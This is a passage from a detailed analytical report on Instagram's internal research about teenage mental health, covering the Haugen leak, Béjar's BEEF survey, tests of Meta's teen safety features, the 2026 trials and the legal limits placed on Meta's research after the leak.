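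This routing meant that few people were asked about each problem, and fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the question about body image. Of these, 22% said Instagram had made things better and 45.5% said it had made no difference. The other 32.5%, at most 48 girls, said it had made things worse, and this is the source of the "one in three" figure. The 32% in the March 2020 presentation is almost certainly the same result, because the study presented there was too small to produce it. Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and teens*, a campaign group's summary of the leaked studies, lists a focus group of 15, ten diaries and seven interviews for that study.

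Even in a random sample of 150, chance alone could move a figure of 32.5% to anywhere between about 25% and 40%. This sample was not random, so the uncertainty is larger.

The percentage also covers only girls who had already reported a problem with their bodies. To find the share of all teenage girls surveyed, it has to be multiplied by the share who reported one:

share of all girls = share with body-image problems × 32.5%

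Fairplay reports that over half of all users had such problems, and that they affected teenagers more than adults. The headline figure of "one in three" falls to 16% if half of the girls had them, and to 24% if three-quarters did.

The figures on suicidal thoughts shrink far more. Another deck, "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive", is their source. It combined focus groups of 40 teenagers in London and Los Angeles with a survey in the United States and Britain. Teenagers taking the survey ticked any feelings they had had in the past month from a list that included loneliness and "Feeling like you wanted to kill yourself". Those who ticked something were then asked whether any of these feelings had started on Instagram.

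Wells and colleagues reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 6% of Americans and 13% of Britons traced those thoughts to Instagram. According to Facebook's notes on the slide deck, only 16 people across both countries gave that answer. The chart also left out everyone who had experienced troubles but said that none of them started on Instagram. This omission roughly doubled the percentages.

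| Group | Share whose suicidal thoughts started on Instagram |
| --- | --- |
| As charted on the slide | 6% (US), 13% (UK) |
| With the omitted teenagers put back, roughly | 3% (US), 6–7% (UK) |
| All 2,605 teenagers surveyed (16 ÷ 2,605) | 0.6% |

Facebook rounded the 0.6% up to "about 1%". That figure is a better guide than 13% to how common the experience was among those surveyed, but it is not necessarily reassuring, because about 22 million American teenagers used Instagram each day and 0.6% of them would be some 130,000 people. Sixteen answers are too few to support that estimate, but they were a good reason to run a larger survey. Mosseri similarly told the newspaper that some of the problems might not be widespread, "but their impact on people may be huge".

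Haugen's complaint to the SEC was less careful than the newspaper. It said that 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram found that the app made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse. That figure, which is unrelated to the British 13%, comes from "Hard Life Moments", which asked the question only of girls who already had such thoughts. Of those girls, 38% said Instagram had made things better.

The concern remains after these denominators are corrected, because Facebook had better surveys. In February 2021 it surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries. Fairplay reports that 37% of all the teenage girls surveyed said they often or always saw posts on Instagram that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance. That is higher than the disputed "one in three", though the question was different. Another study surveyed about 100,000 people in 2020 and combined their answers with records of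 what they had seen on the app. People who saw more celebrities in their main feed compared themselves with others more negatively, while those who saw more celebrities in Stories, Instagram's less polished, short-lived posts, did so less negatively.

### Facebook's rebuttal

Pratiti Raychoudhury, the company's head of research, gave its main answer in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021). Raychoudhury wrote that for 11 of 12 issues, more of the teenage girls who struggled with the issue said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. The exception was body image, though most girls still reported improvement or no effect.

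| Girls who had recently experienced | Better | No impact | Worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Body-image problems | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

These figures weakened the case for the word "toxic" in the newspaper's headline. The article had not quoted the slide before the famous one, which was titled "Instagram Is More Likely To Make Things Better Than Worse". Raychoudhury also explained that the claim about teenagers blaming Instagram for rising anxiety and depression came from the 40 people in the focus groups. The researchers had recruited most of them because they were struggling. The slide described their reaction as "unprompted", but the moderators' discussion guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse.

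Some of the rebuttal was weaker. Raychoudhury complained that the newspaper had not made clear that "one in three" referred only to girls with body-image problems, but the article said the slide summarised research about "teen girls who experience the issues". She also wrote that teenagers were roughly three times as likely to say that Instagram made them feel better about their lives as to say it made them feel worse, but the American numbers she gave were 346 against 137, a ratio of about two and a half.

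More seriously, she said the research "did not measure causal relationships", which is true, but then offered the same answers as evidence that Instagram helps struggling teenagers. These uses are incompatible, because a girl's judgment that Instagram eased her loneliness is no more reliable than her judgment that it worsened her body image.

On 29 September Facebook published both decks with a note on nearly every slide. Many of the notes are useful, including those about the 16 respondents and a chart with two figures swapped. Others reinterpret the researchers' work. The company called the wording of some slide headlines "myopic", and where the researchers had stated their objectives, it wrote that "contrary to" those objectives the study was designed only to understand users' perceptions. The notes show how Facebook wanted outsiders to read the slides in 2021, but its executives may have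 read them differently in 2019.

Facebook chose to release only two slide decks, and The Wall Street Journal responded by publishing six of the studies. At Haugen's hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn listed findings that Facebook had left out, including that 66% of teenage girls and 40% of teenage boys on Instagram experienced negative social comparison.

The company's one large concession was to pause its plan for an Instagram for children under 13. The rationale for the project was that these children were already using Instagram against its rules; Facebook had recently deleted 600,000 such accounts. Forty-four state attorneys general had urged the company to stop. Mosseri told Wells and colleagues that the project was still in the works, but he paused it less than two weeks after their article. Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* covers the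 release of the decks two days later. The research was up to two years old by then and had not stopped the plan, but publication and the political pressure that followed did.

Zuckerberg replied in a Facebook post after Haugen's testimony on 5 October. He denied that Facebook put profit over safety. He argued that a company that wanted to ignore research would not have built such a large research programme, and that advertisers did not want their ads next to angry content. He also warned that attacking companies for studying their own effects would teach them that it was safer not to do such research.

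The charge was that executives did not act on the research, and the company's defence of its research programme did not answer that. A former Instagram researcher told Wells and colleagues, "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses." Mark Zuckerberg's warning that such criticism would discourage companies from studying their products was a stronger argument, because a rival that had never studied teenagers would have had no slides to leak. The warning partly applied to Facebook itself, since he raised changing the company's own research in a private email.

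### Did Instagram harm teenagers?

Haugen told senators that Facebook's products harm children and that the company had repeatedly misled the public about what its research showed. These are separate claims, since executives could have concealed worrying findings that later turned out to be wrong, or spoken honestly about a harmful product. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had helped lead the states' lawsuits against tobacco companies, combined the two claims at the hearing. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record, he said that the tobacco companies had known their product caused cancer and had concealed the files.

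On the first claim, the slides were much weaker than the evidence against cigarettes. A girl who says Instagram made her feel worse is comparing her mood with how she would have felt without it, which she can't observe. The psychologist Candice Odgers told NPR (*Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think*, 2021) that media coverage and adult disapproval had already primed teenagers to blame social media. In her own study of 2,100 young adolescents, digital technology use had almost no connection with measures of distress, apart from a small increase in behaviour problems. (NPR disclosed that Facebook gave it money and that the reporter's husband had taken a job there.) Stuart Ritchie, a psychologist quoted by Feifer, thought that asking people what causes their own mental health was "hardly a reliable way" to find the truth.

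But Odgers's result concerns the average teenager, and if an app helps 10% of its users and hurts another 10% equally, the average effect is zero. A nationally representative survey by the researcher Vicky Rideout found something like this. 43% of young people said social media usually made them feel better when they were depressed, stressed or anxious, and 17% said it made them feel worse. A small group with severe depression seemed to feel both effects more strongly. Angela Guarda, who directs an eating-disorders programme at Johns Hopkins Hospital, estimated that social media played a role in the disorders of about half her patients. She sees only people who are already ill, so her estimate doesn't measure how common the problem is, but it is consistent with harm to a vulnerable minority.

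Better causal evidence came later, from a study of Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges in the mid-2000s. Researchers compared students' mental health as the site spread and found that it increased symptoms associated with depression and anxiety. Alexey Makarin, one of the study's economists, told Science News in *Social media harms teens' mental health, mounting evidence shows. What now?* that he "definitely" objected to the claim that no causal evidence existed. The study provides little direct evidence about Instagram or younger teenagers, because it covered college students and an early version of Facebook.

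The leaked research gave Facebook strong reasons to investigate body image and to test changes for vulnerable teenagers, but it did not show how many teenagers Instagram had harmed. Haugen's claim that Facebook's own research had repeatedly confirmed that it was "generating self-harm and self-hate" went beyond what the slides showed.

Haugen's argument for giving outsiders access to the company's data is stronger. She told the Senate that scientists could independently test filtered cigarettes, but nobody outside Facebook could check its claims. Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford researcher whose studies had found little correlation between social media use and depression, similarly told Wells and colleagues that the industry already had the data and that scientists needed access to it.

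### Did executives say what they knew?

The documents are much stronger evidence here, because the reader only needs to compare what staff had reported with what executives said afterwards, not establish what Instagram does to teenagers. Top executives had reviewed the Instagram research, and a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it.

In March 2021 a congressional committee asked Zuckerberg about children and mental health. He answered that, in the research he had seen, using social apps to connect with other people "can have positive mental-health benefits". That was true, and his own staff's surveys supported it, but it left out the results on body image. In May Mosseri told reporters that the effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". This agreed with much of the academic literature on the average effect, but it gave parents no indication that his researchers had identified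 teenage girls as a group with a particular problem.

The clearest failure was Facebook's response in August 2021, when Blumenthal and Blackburn asked Zuckerberg to release the company's research on young people's mental health. Facebook sent back six pages that included none of its own studies, and wrote that it knew of no consensus on how much screen time was too much. It said it kept internal research confidential "to promote frank and open dialogue". That reason was legitimate, and people did misread some slides after the leak, which partly supports it. But Facebook could have sent a summary with the caveats it published a few weeks later.

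Outside experts got similar treatment. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who believes that social media harms teenagers, visited the company in January 2020 for a briefing on Instagram's efforts against bullying and social pressure. He said nobody suggested that the company had internal research showing a problem. In public, executives preferred to cite Przybylski's group. Instagram's response to the leak, *Using research to improve your experience*, called the research on well-being "mixed". That was a fair description, but the company could have offered it, with its own results, well before the leak.

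### The claim that Facebook misled investors

Haugen's complaints rested on securities law, which forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that matter to them but does not forbid selling a harmful product. According to Just Security's *SEC Complaints Fallout from the Facebook Files*, the complaint about teenagers gave three reasons why the harm mattered to investors: families who knew of it might leave, taking advertising revenue with them; some investors would refuse to own the shares on ethical grounds; and others would fear new regulation. Going to the SEC also gave Haugen legal protection, because a 2010 law bars companies from retaliating against employees who report to the agency.

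The SEC must by law review such complaints but can choose whether to investigate. It told CBS News that it does not comment on whether an investigation exists. In February 2022, Haugen's lawyers filed two more complaints, on misinformation about COVID-19 and climate change, Gizmodo reported.

Her theory has gone further in a private lawsuit. Investors led by an Ohio public pension fund sued in November 2021, alleging that false statements had inflated Meta's share price until the leak brought it down. They challenged 60 statements about cross-check, feed ranking, young users and user numbers. On user numbers, they cited an internal presentation, according to which existing users had opened between 32% and 56% of a sample of 5,000 new accounts.

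In September 2024, a judge ruled on Meta's request to dismiss the investors' case. At that stage she had to assume that their factual allegations were true, but they still had to set out each falsehood in detail and give strong grounds for thinking that the speaker had acted deliberately or with deliberate recklessness. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she threw out a finance chief's remark that he thought Facebook did more for safety than anyone else in the industry, because it was an opinion and too vague to mislead an investor. But she found that calling it "simply false" that Facebook amplifies ideas people disagree with was more than opinion, because evidence could prove that statement right or wrong.

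The investors' claims about young users were the most successful. Mosseri had described Instagram's effects on teenage girls as "bi-directional", with small benefits and small harms. The judge found that the investors had cited enough internal research to sufficiently allege that such statements were false or misleading, Courthouse News reported. She also found their allegations about intent and financial loss sufficient, according to Mondaq's *Northern District of California Pares Claims in Putative Class Action*. The case had reached discovery by early 2026, according to *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers, BLB&G.

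The claim about Mosseri will be harder to prove than to plead. The investors allege that the research showed Instagram "caused or worsened" mental health problems, but Meta can point to the survey questions, the sample sizes and the many girls who reported benefits. "Bi-directional" is a reasonable description of the survey responses. The investors also allege that executives told them little research existed on how Instagram affected children. That claim is easier to test, because a court would only have to count the studies Facebook had already done.

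## Arturo Béjar's survey, email and testimony, 2021–2026

On the evening of Haugen's Senate testimony, 5 October 2021, Arturo Béjar, a contractor at Instagram, emailed Zuckerberg about what the company's own surveys showed. He went public two years later.

Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015. He ran the Protect & Care group, which handled security, child safety and the tools people used to report problems, and he reviewed products with Zuckerberg, Sandberg and Cox every six months. Béjar told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) that his team learned in those years that well over 90% of the issues users reported broke no company rule. The team also learned that teenagers would use a reporting tool if it helped them. The share of 13- and 14-year-olds who finished the tool's questions rose from 11% to 82% as the team developed it with teenagers.

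Béjar returned in 2019 as a part-time contractor for Instagram's well-being team, after his daughter and her friends had repeatedly received unwanted sexual advances on the app. Most of the earlier tools were gone, and he found nobody on the new team who knew about them.

### The BEEF survey

In November 2020 Béjar and his colleagues proposed that Instagram set formal goals for reducing "bad experiences", as defined by users. Instagram did not adopt everything they asked for but gave them more resources, according to Béjar (2023), in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*. They used these resources to build the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF, and an accompanying survey. Particle.news' *Meta Presses Key Witness Over Teen Harm Research* reports that nearly 238,000 users took part in June and July 2021. It wrongly describes them all as aged 13 to 15; the survey covered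 all ages.

Slides by Instagram (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, describe the survey's design. Each person answered five questions, chosen at random from 22, such as "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" They could answer yes, during the last seven days; yes, but longer ago; or no. The middle option was meant to reduce over-reporting, because people who can only say yes or no about the past week tend to include older experiences. People who reported recent problems then answered follow-up questions about one of them.

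In the previous week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of their five issues. The 22 issues included seeing too many ads, the app crashing, and too few people seeing one's posts, so this does not mean that Instagram harmed half its users.

The answers about particular harms are more useful, but two versions of the figures for 13- to 15-year-olds have circulated. Company researchers first gave Béjar percentages that covered only the teenagers who had reported some bad experience. To get the share of everyone that age, those figures have to be multiplied by the 54.1% of the age group who had reported one. For unwanted sexual advances,

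24.4% × 54.1% ≈ 13%

which matches the corrected figure the researchers later gave him. The same rough conversion works for the other two results he quoted.

| Experience in the previous seven days | Of 13- to 15-year-olds with any bad experience | Of all 13- to 15-year-olds, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 39.4% | 21% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13% |
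| Were the target of bullying | 21.8% | 12% |

Claims Journal (2026) reported that 19% of the same age group had seen nudity or sexual images they did not want to see. Girls were about twice as likely as boys to feel worse about themselves (27.4% compared with 14.6%), while boys were more likely to be bullied (14.4% compared with 8.6%).

Meta's spokesman Stone questioned the survey because it was worldwide and did not precisely define unwanted advances, according to afridaynews (2023), a blog that reposted The Wall Street Journal's article about Béjar. In a 2025 deposition, Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". Although respondents could have counted a clumsy message from a classmate as an unwanted advance, 93.8% of users of all ages who reported an advance said it came from someone they did not know, and 2.1% said it came from someone they knew offline. Because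 the survey was worldwide, the 13% figure is not specific to American teenagers, whose rate may be higher or lower.

The survey also tested Instagram's safety work, though this part of it has received much less attention. The company had withheld the changes that Instagram's community teams made in the first half of 2021 from a random "holdout" group of users. Researchers asked both this group and users who had the changes about the issues those teams were working on, with a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Users with the changes were less likely to report disturbing violence or difficulty posting, and more likely to worry about data privacy. The researchers found no significant difference on the other issues. Some projects may have needed more than half a year to show an effect, but the comparison was an unusually good way for the company to find out whether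 its safety features worked.

### How prevalence can be low when many teenagers report harm

In November 2021 Meta published the prevalence of bullying and harassment for the first time. NDTV reported that Instagram users saw such content 5 to 6 times in every 10,000 views. That figure is compatible with a survey in which about 12% of young teenagers had been bullied within a week, because prevalence is a share of views and the survey result is a share of people.

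Take 1,000 invented teenagers who each see 1,000 posts a week, which makes a million views. At a prevalence of 0.05%, or 5 in 10,000, 500 of those views are of rule-breaking posts. If chance alone decides who sees them, the share of teenagers who see at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

In reality some teenagers see more of these posts than others, because they follow nastier accounts or have crueller classmates. If 100 of the teenagers see five each and the rest see none, the share who see any falls to 10%, but prevalence is still 0.05%.

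Suppose another 1,000 of the million views are of posts that hurt someone but break no rule, and these reach 200 other teenagers. The share with a bad experience rises to 30%, but prevalence does not change. (Two such posts for every rule-breaking one is a cautious guess, given what Béjar's team had found about user reports.) If 50 more teenagers receive a sexual advance in a private message, the share reaches 35%, but prevalence is still 0.05% because it is calculated from views of posts.

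Of the users who reported an unwanted advance, 68.6% said it came by private message. Reuters' *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram report seeing* (2026) reports that Mosseri said in his deposition that most sexually explicit images were also sent by private message, and that Meta had to consider users' privacy when reviewing them. Privacy does limit Meta's ability to read people's messages, but the company can still ask recipients about them.

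Outsiders also cannot always recognise a hurtful post. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that bullying is "highly personal by nature" and harder for software to detect than other violations. When Béjar's earlier team looked at the incidents that teenagers rated as most intense, the content seemed harmless to the staff in half of them.

Prevalence is still worth measuring. *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (Davis and Bhattacharyya, 2021) presented it as a benchmark for whether Meta was reducing the problem, and it can serve as one as long as the rules stay the same. Béjar complained that executives cited it when people asked how many teenagers were having bad experiences, which it does not measure. Rosen had done much the same when he responded to Haugen's interview by citing the prevalence of hate speech.

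### The email of 5 October 2021

Béjar raised the matter with Cox, Sandberg and Mosseri before he emailed Zuckerberg, and he copied all three on the email. Colleagues, including some senior ones, checked the email for him before he sent it. He wrote that he believed the executives cared deeply about users, and that he might be wrong.

His main statistic was that 51% of Instagram users had a bad or harmful experience each week, 1% of those users reported it, and 2% of the reports led to removal. Out of 100,000 users, that would be 51,000 with bad experiences, 510 reports and about 10 removals. The 51% is almost certainly the survey's total, which includes crashes and excess ads. Users don't report posts when the app crashes, so the comparison makes the reporting system look worse than it was. He also quoted the uncorrected figures for teenagers.

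These errors did not affect his central example. Two weeks earlier his daughter, then 16, had posted about cars, and someone had commented "Get back to the kitchen." The comment did not break any rules. She could delete it or block the person, who would then do the same to someone else.

Béjar did not ask for stricter rules or more moderators. He asked the company to fund work on three questions:

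- What content gives users bad experiences, and how intense are they?
- How much of that content breaks the rules?
- Which visible changes to the product would improve behaviour over time, such as telling people that a comment had hurt someone?

Sandberg replied only to Béjar, not to the other executives, according to afridaynews. Béjar testified that she expressed sympathy for his daughter but offered no concrete ideas. Mosseri asked for a meeting, and Béjar sent him a second email on 14 October with the corrected figures. By Béjar's account, Mosseri acknowledged the problem when they met. Béjar's testimony mentions no answer from Cox. Zuckerberg never replied. Béjar found this unusual and could not remember it happening before. His contract work ended later that month.

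Meta says it did respond, and that surveys like this one led to features such as a warning before someone posts a potentially offensive comment. In 2022 it added "kindness reminders" that ask people to be respectful in private messages, which is close to what Béjar had wanted. But the reminders appeared only when someone sent a message request to a creator, so an ordinary teenager got no benefit (Ortutay, 2023, *Former Facebook contractor who emailed Zuckerberg about child safety concerns briefs Congress*). In September 2023, Béjar could still find no way for a teenager to mark a conversation as an unwanted sexual advance.

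Nobody refused Béjar's requests. His case was therefore closer to that of Sophie Zhang, whose warnings nobody was clearly responsible for handling, than to Zuckerberg's decision on cosmetic-surgery filters, which was an override. The researchers had planned to repeat the survey every six months and had scheduled a second version for December 2021. According to *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress*, Stone told Fung that Meta no longer ran the survey by November 2023 but still ran many others.

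### The Senate hearing of November 2023

In 2023 government investigators subpoenaed Béjar to testify about his emails. He said he realised that two years had passed and nothing had changed. He told his story to The Wall Street Journal and appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 7 November.

A few months after receiving the emails, Mosseri told the Senate that Instagram researched complex issues like bullying and made changes. When Senator Blackburn read this statement to Béjar, he said he agreed about the research but not about the changes.

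Béjar wanted the law to require companies to survey teenagers regularly and publish the results every quarter, as they do their earnings. He also proposed a button for unwanted contact that offered reasons in teenagers' own language, such as "It's gross." Companies would pay penalties if fewer than 90% of teenagers said that they knew what to do when something bad happened and that doing it helped. None of these measures would require Meta to decide whether a particular comment breaks a rule. He told Ortutay that he did not expect the reforms to cost Meta much revenue, although he had no test results to support this.

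Some of his claims went further than his evidence. He called the 13% figure evidence of what was probably the largest-scale sexual harassment of teenagers ever, but the survey did not ask how serious each advance was, and no comparable figure exists for most other places where teenagers spend time. The uncorrected figure of more than 25% also stayed in use after it was corrected. Fung reported that Béjar cited it at the hearing, though his written testimony gave the lower figure. A week later, in a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2023), six senators told Zuckerberg that a quarter of young teenagers had reported unwanted advances, and asked for every reply to Béjar's emails and every internal message about them.

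Meta said in a statement that countless people inside and outside the company worked on young people's safety every day, and that it had introduced over 30 tools for teenagers and their families. The next dispute was over whether those tools worked.

### Teen Accounts and the 2025 test

In September 2024 Meta announced Teen Accounts and said it would automatically move all teenagers on Instagram into them. These accounts were private by default and had the strictest settings for messages and sensitive content. Instagram reminded teenagers to leave after 60 minutes of use each day and muted their notifications from 10 pm to 7 am. Anyone under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Automatic enrollment addressed one of the main criticisms of Meta's earlier features, that almost nobody had turned them on.

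Béjar began testing the protections himself in March 2025. He repeated the tests in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, an academic research group. Campaigners published the results in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025). Two of the other organisations behind the report were founded by parents whose children had died.

The testers started from Meta's public list of 53 Instagram safety announcements and left out four that were not mainly about safety and two that they had no sound way to test. To test the remaining 47, they set up accounts for three roles: a teenager who sometimes tries to get around the restrictions, a supervising parent, and an adult or another teenager who wants to cause harm. They kept the default settings and tested the accounts when they were new and again after two weeks.

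| Rating | Meaning | Features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | Ineffective or no longer available | 30 (64%) |
| Yellow | Reduced harm, with notable limitations | 9 (19%) |
| Green | Worked as advertised | 8 (17%) |

The Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk* reports that adults could easily message teenagers who did not follow them, although Meta had first announced a block on this in 2021. Horwitz reported for Reuters that a filter for bullying messages failed to react to the phrases Meta had used to advertise it, and that a feature meant to steer teenagers away from self-harm content never appeared. The overnight "quiet mode" and the parental permissions worked.

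Stone called the findings misleading, and in places "dangerously misleading". He said that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Both sides could be right, since a filter that a determined tester can beat may still block much of what ordinary teenagers would otherwise see. The test showed whether a protection fails under set conditions, not how often it fails in daily use. The red category also mixes broken features with discontinued ones such as "Take a Break", so it doesn't mean that 30 current protections failed. But Meta still listed the discontinued features without saying they had been discontinued, and Stone's statement gave no figures for the improvements he described.

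Meta's own safety staff warned, in documents Horwitz saw, that the company had not maintained its systems for detecting eating-disorder and self-harm content. As a result, it could not reliably keep such posts out of teenagers' recommendations, as it had promised to do. Staff also wrote that the list of blocked search terms used by possible child predators was out of date. Stone said Meta had since fixed that list by combining a new automated system with human input. When Reuters tested Instagram's search, the term "skinny thighs" was blocked, but a teenager's test account found anorexia-related content by leaving out the space.

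Other platforms had similar problems to Instagram's. In a later test of four platforms, described by the Social Science Research Council, researchers judged 51 of 86 advertised child-safety features to be broken, hard to find in settings or missing.

### The trials of 2026

Béjar was a key witness against Meta at four trials in 2026, in New Mexico, Los Angeles, Tennessee and Oakland. In New Mexico in February, he testified that colleagues outside the safety teams had "whittled down" proposals during approvals (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Gave Short Shrift To Safety Efforts, Ex-Exec Testifies*). The internal emails about private accounts for teenagers describe a similar process.

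*Meta assails former executive at New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026) reported that Meta's lawyers challenged Béjar's testing by asking why he had been "lingering" on "disgusting" videos. This was a fair question about method, because a recommendation system learns from what people stop to watch. A test in which someone pauses on such videos can show what Instagram can recommend, but not what a typical teenager gets.

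Béjar was the states' first witness in Oakland in August. He said that if Zuckerberg made something a priority, "mountains move in months". He also said Meta could flag potentially millions of users it suspected were under 13, but followed a "don't ask, don't tell" policy because that was more profitable in the long run. He called safety features such as break reminders "designed to fail" because they were optional or easy to ignore. According to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), he compared them to an air bag that the driver must switch on for every trip.

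Instagram's experience with hidden like counts supports Béjar's view of optional settings, but it does not show whether anyone meant the features to fail. Fortune reported that Mosseri, testifying a week later, objected to how much the states' lawyer emphasized the small number of people who used the break feature.

Under cross-examination Béjar conceded several points:

- Meta employed hundreds of people on safety, including some he considered well qualified.
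- None of the risks he had worked on had been solved.
- He had not worked directly with Zuckerberg during his second period, and as a contractor he lacked access to some of the company's resources.
- He had not foreseen the harm his daughter would face when he helped her open her Instagram account, which she still has.

The second of these does not fit easily with his remark to Ortutay in 2023 that the solution was not complicated. He had spent six years on these problems, with regular access to Zuckerberg, and had not solved them either. But he was asking for less than a full solution. He wanted a way for teenagers to say that a message was unwanted, which was probably simple to build.

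Béjar's distance from Zuckerberg matters more, because it makes him a weaker witness on why Zuckerberg made particular decisions between 2019 and 2021. He can say with authority what the survey found and what happened to his email. His opinion of Zuckerberg has also changed a great deal. In 2021 he wrote that the executives cared deeply about users, but he later told the Oakland jury, "You just cannot trust Mark Zuckerberg with kids," Claims Journal reported. Five years without a reply may explain the change, or he may have been polite in 2021 because he wanted funding.

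Meta had tried to block Béjar from testifying. On 7 August it told the judge that he had destroyed evidence by exchanging disappearing messages with state attorneys general on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to MLex's *Meta asks US judge to block Bejar testimony* (2026), the company said he had ignored several notices to preserve records, a subpoena and a court order, and had acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. He testified on 18 August.

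If Meta's account is accurate, the jury lost a chance to see how closely Béjar had worked with the states and whether they had shaped what he said. That would be a good reason to discount his more sweeping opinions, but not the survey slides or the 2021 email, which Meta's own staff produced or received before any of these cases began.

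## Limits on internal research after the leak, 2021–2026

On 15 September 2021, the day after The Wall Street Journal reported on the Instagram research, Zuckerberg wrote to Sandberg, Clegg and other top executives that "recent events have made me consider whether we should change our approach" to research on social issues. Three weeks later, he warned publicly that criticism would discourage such research.

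New Mexico obtained the email in discovery for its lawsuit against Meta, and it became public early in 2026. Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a copy of The Verge's report, quotes the email at length along with several replies.

Zuckerberg thought Meta was worse off for looking for problems on its apps. As far as he understood, Apple did not study such problems or have anyone moderating content, and it treated what people did on its platform as their own responsibility. "This has worked surprisingly well for them," he wrote. Meta also reported more child sexual abuse material than its peers, and he thought this made its apps seem to contain more. He was right about that, since the number of reports depends partly on how hard a company searches. But Apple had less to study than Meta, because its messaging service does not recommend strangers' posts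 to teenagers.

*Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) describes Zuckerberg as asking whether Meta should stop researching mental health harms. The passages The Verge quoted are less definite. In them, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta deserved praise for this work and left open what should change, but all the rivals he named as escaping criticism did less research.

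Javier Olivan, who succeeded Sandberg as chief operating officer in 2022, defended the research as "the responsible thing to do" but suggested restricting it to areas with "some clear degree of correlation" between a problem and use of the company's products. David Ginsberg, who had asked for well-being engineers in 2019, largely agreed. The flaw in Olivan's limit is that nobody knows whether a problem is correlated with use until someone has studied it.

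A few days later Rosen set out options, with arguments for and against each. They ranged from centralising the teams that studied highly sensitive topics, so that Meta could control access to their work, to disbanding them and paying outsiders when it needed research. The executives recommended centralising the teams and planned to announce this just after Mosseri testified to Congress. Mosseri objected that the plan would leak and "make it look like I was hiding something", and Meta announced it before he testified.

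### New controls on research

In October 2021 the company also made some internal discussion groups on safety and elections private, The New York Times reported. Haugen had found much of her material on boards that staff across the company could read, so this was an obvious precaution. The change also made engineers on other teams less likely to come across findings about their own products.

In September 2025, The Washington Post reported on documents that current and former Meta employees had given to Congress. According to the report, within weeks of the leak Meta's lawyers suggested two ways to reduce the risk of research on sensitive subjects such as children and harassment. Researchers could involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications from opponents in court. They could also describe findings more cautiously and avoid words such as "illegal".

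In September 2022, according to The Wall Street Journal, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team. About two dozen people, including engineers and ethicists, had looked for possible harms in new products and in changes to existing ones. Meta said most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company, much as it had said of the civic integrity team. The closure came a year after the leak, when the company was cutting costs, so it is weak evidence that the leak made Meta retreat from research.

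Meta's reluctance to research harm from its products began before Haugen's leak, since the company had stopped Project Mercury before she left. After the leak, however, lawyers had more say in what researchers studied and wrote down.

### The youth study and the slide deck

The best evidence of the lawyers' role is four sets of messages that Meta researchers wrote to each other between November 2022 and July 2023. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law, and Meta handed over the messages in discovery. The District's lawyers noticed that the messages seemed to contain legal advice and alerted Meta, which took them back. The District then asked the court to rule that Meta could not keep them confidential.

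Three of the four concern MYST, a study Meta ran with the University of Chicago on young people's social and emotional lives. The fourth concerns a slide deck on harmful content that the well-being team was preparing for Instagram's leaders. Two judges read all four and described them differently.

| Document | District of Columbia judge | Federal magistrate judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | Lawyers advised removing passages that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them | Staff discussed changing the MYST proposal but in the end kept the wording |
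| 3 | Lawyers tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health | Staff discussed redesigning the study with lawyers, but nobody advised them to alter evidence |
| 4 | Lawyers gave advice about a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content | Lawyers suggested edits to the slides, which did change |

Researchers wrote these messages, so most of the legal advice in them is second-hand. A frustrated researcher may make a lawyer's caution sound like a ban.

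Part of what is probably Document 3 became public in October 2026. In *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, the philosopher of science O'Connor (2026) quotes a message that begins "Legal is trying to block or redesign the Youth Social Emotional Trends Study". The researchers then asked what the lawyers would accept, including "If we were to include more positively oriented questions would legal approve?" They also understood that the lawyers would not approve any longitudinal study, and asked whether one not specifically about Facebook or Instagram would be possible.

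Each of these changes would have made harm harder to find. If the "Hard Life Moments" survey had covered only benefits, it would have missed the girls who said Instagram made their body-image problems worse. In a longitudinal study, researchers question the same people repeatedly, so they can see whether heavy use came before or after a teenager's depression, which a single survey can't show. Meta would learn little about its own apps from a study of social media in general.

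O'Connor, a critic of the industry, infers the lawyers' motives from what the researchers wrote. But the researchers' questions show that they were redesigning a study around what lawyers would approve. The lawyers didn't stop MYST altogether, since staff later finalised it.

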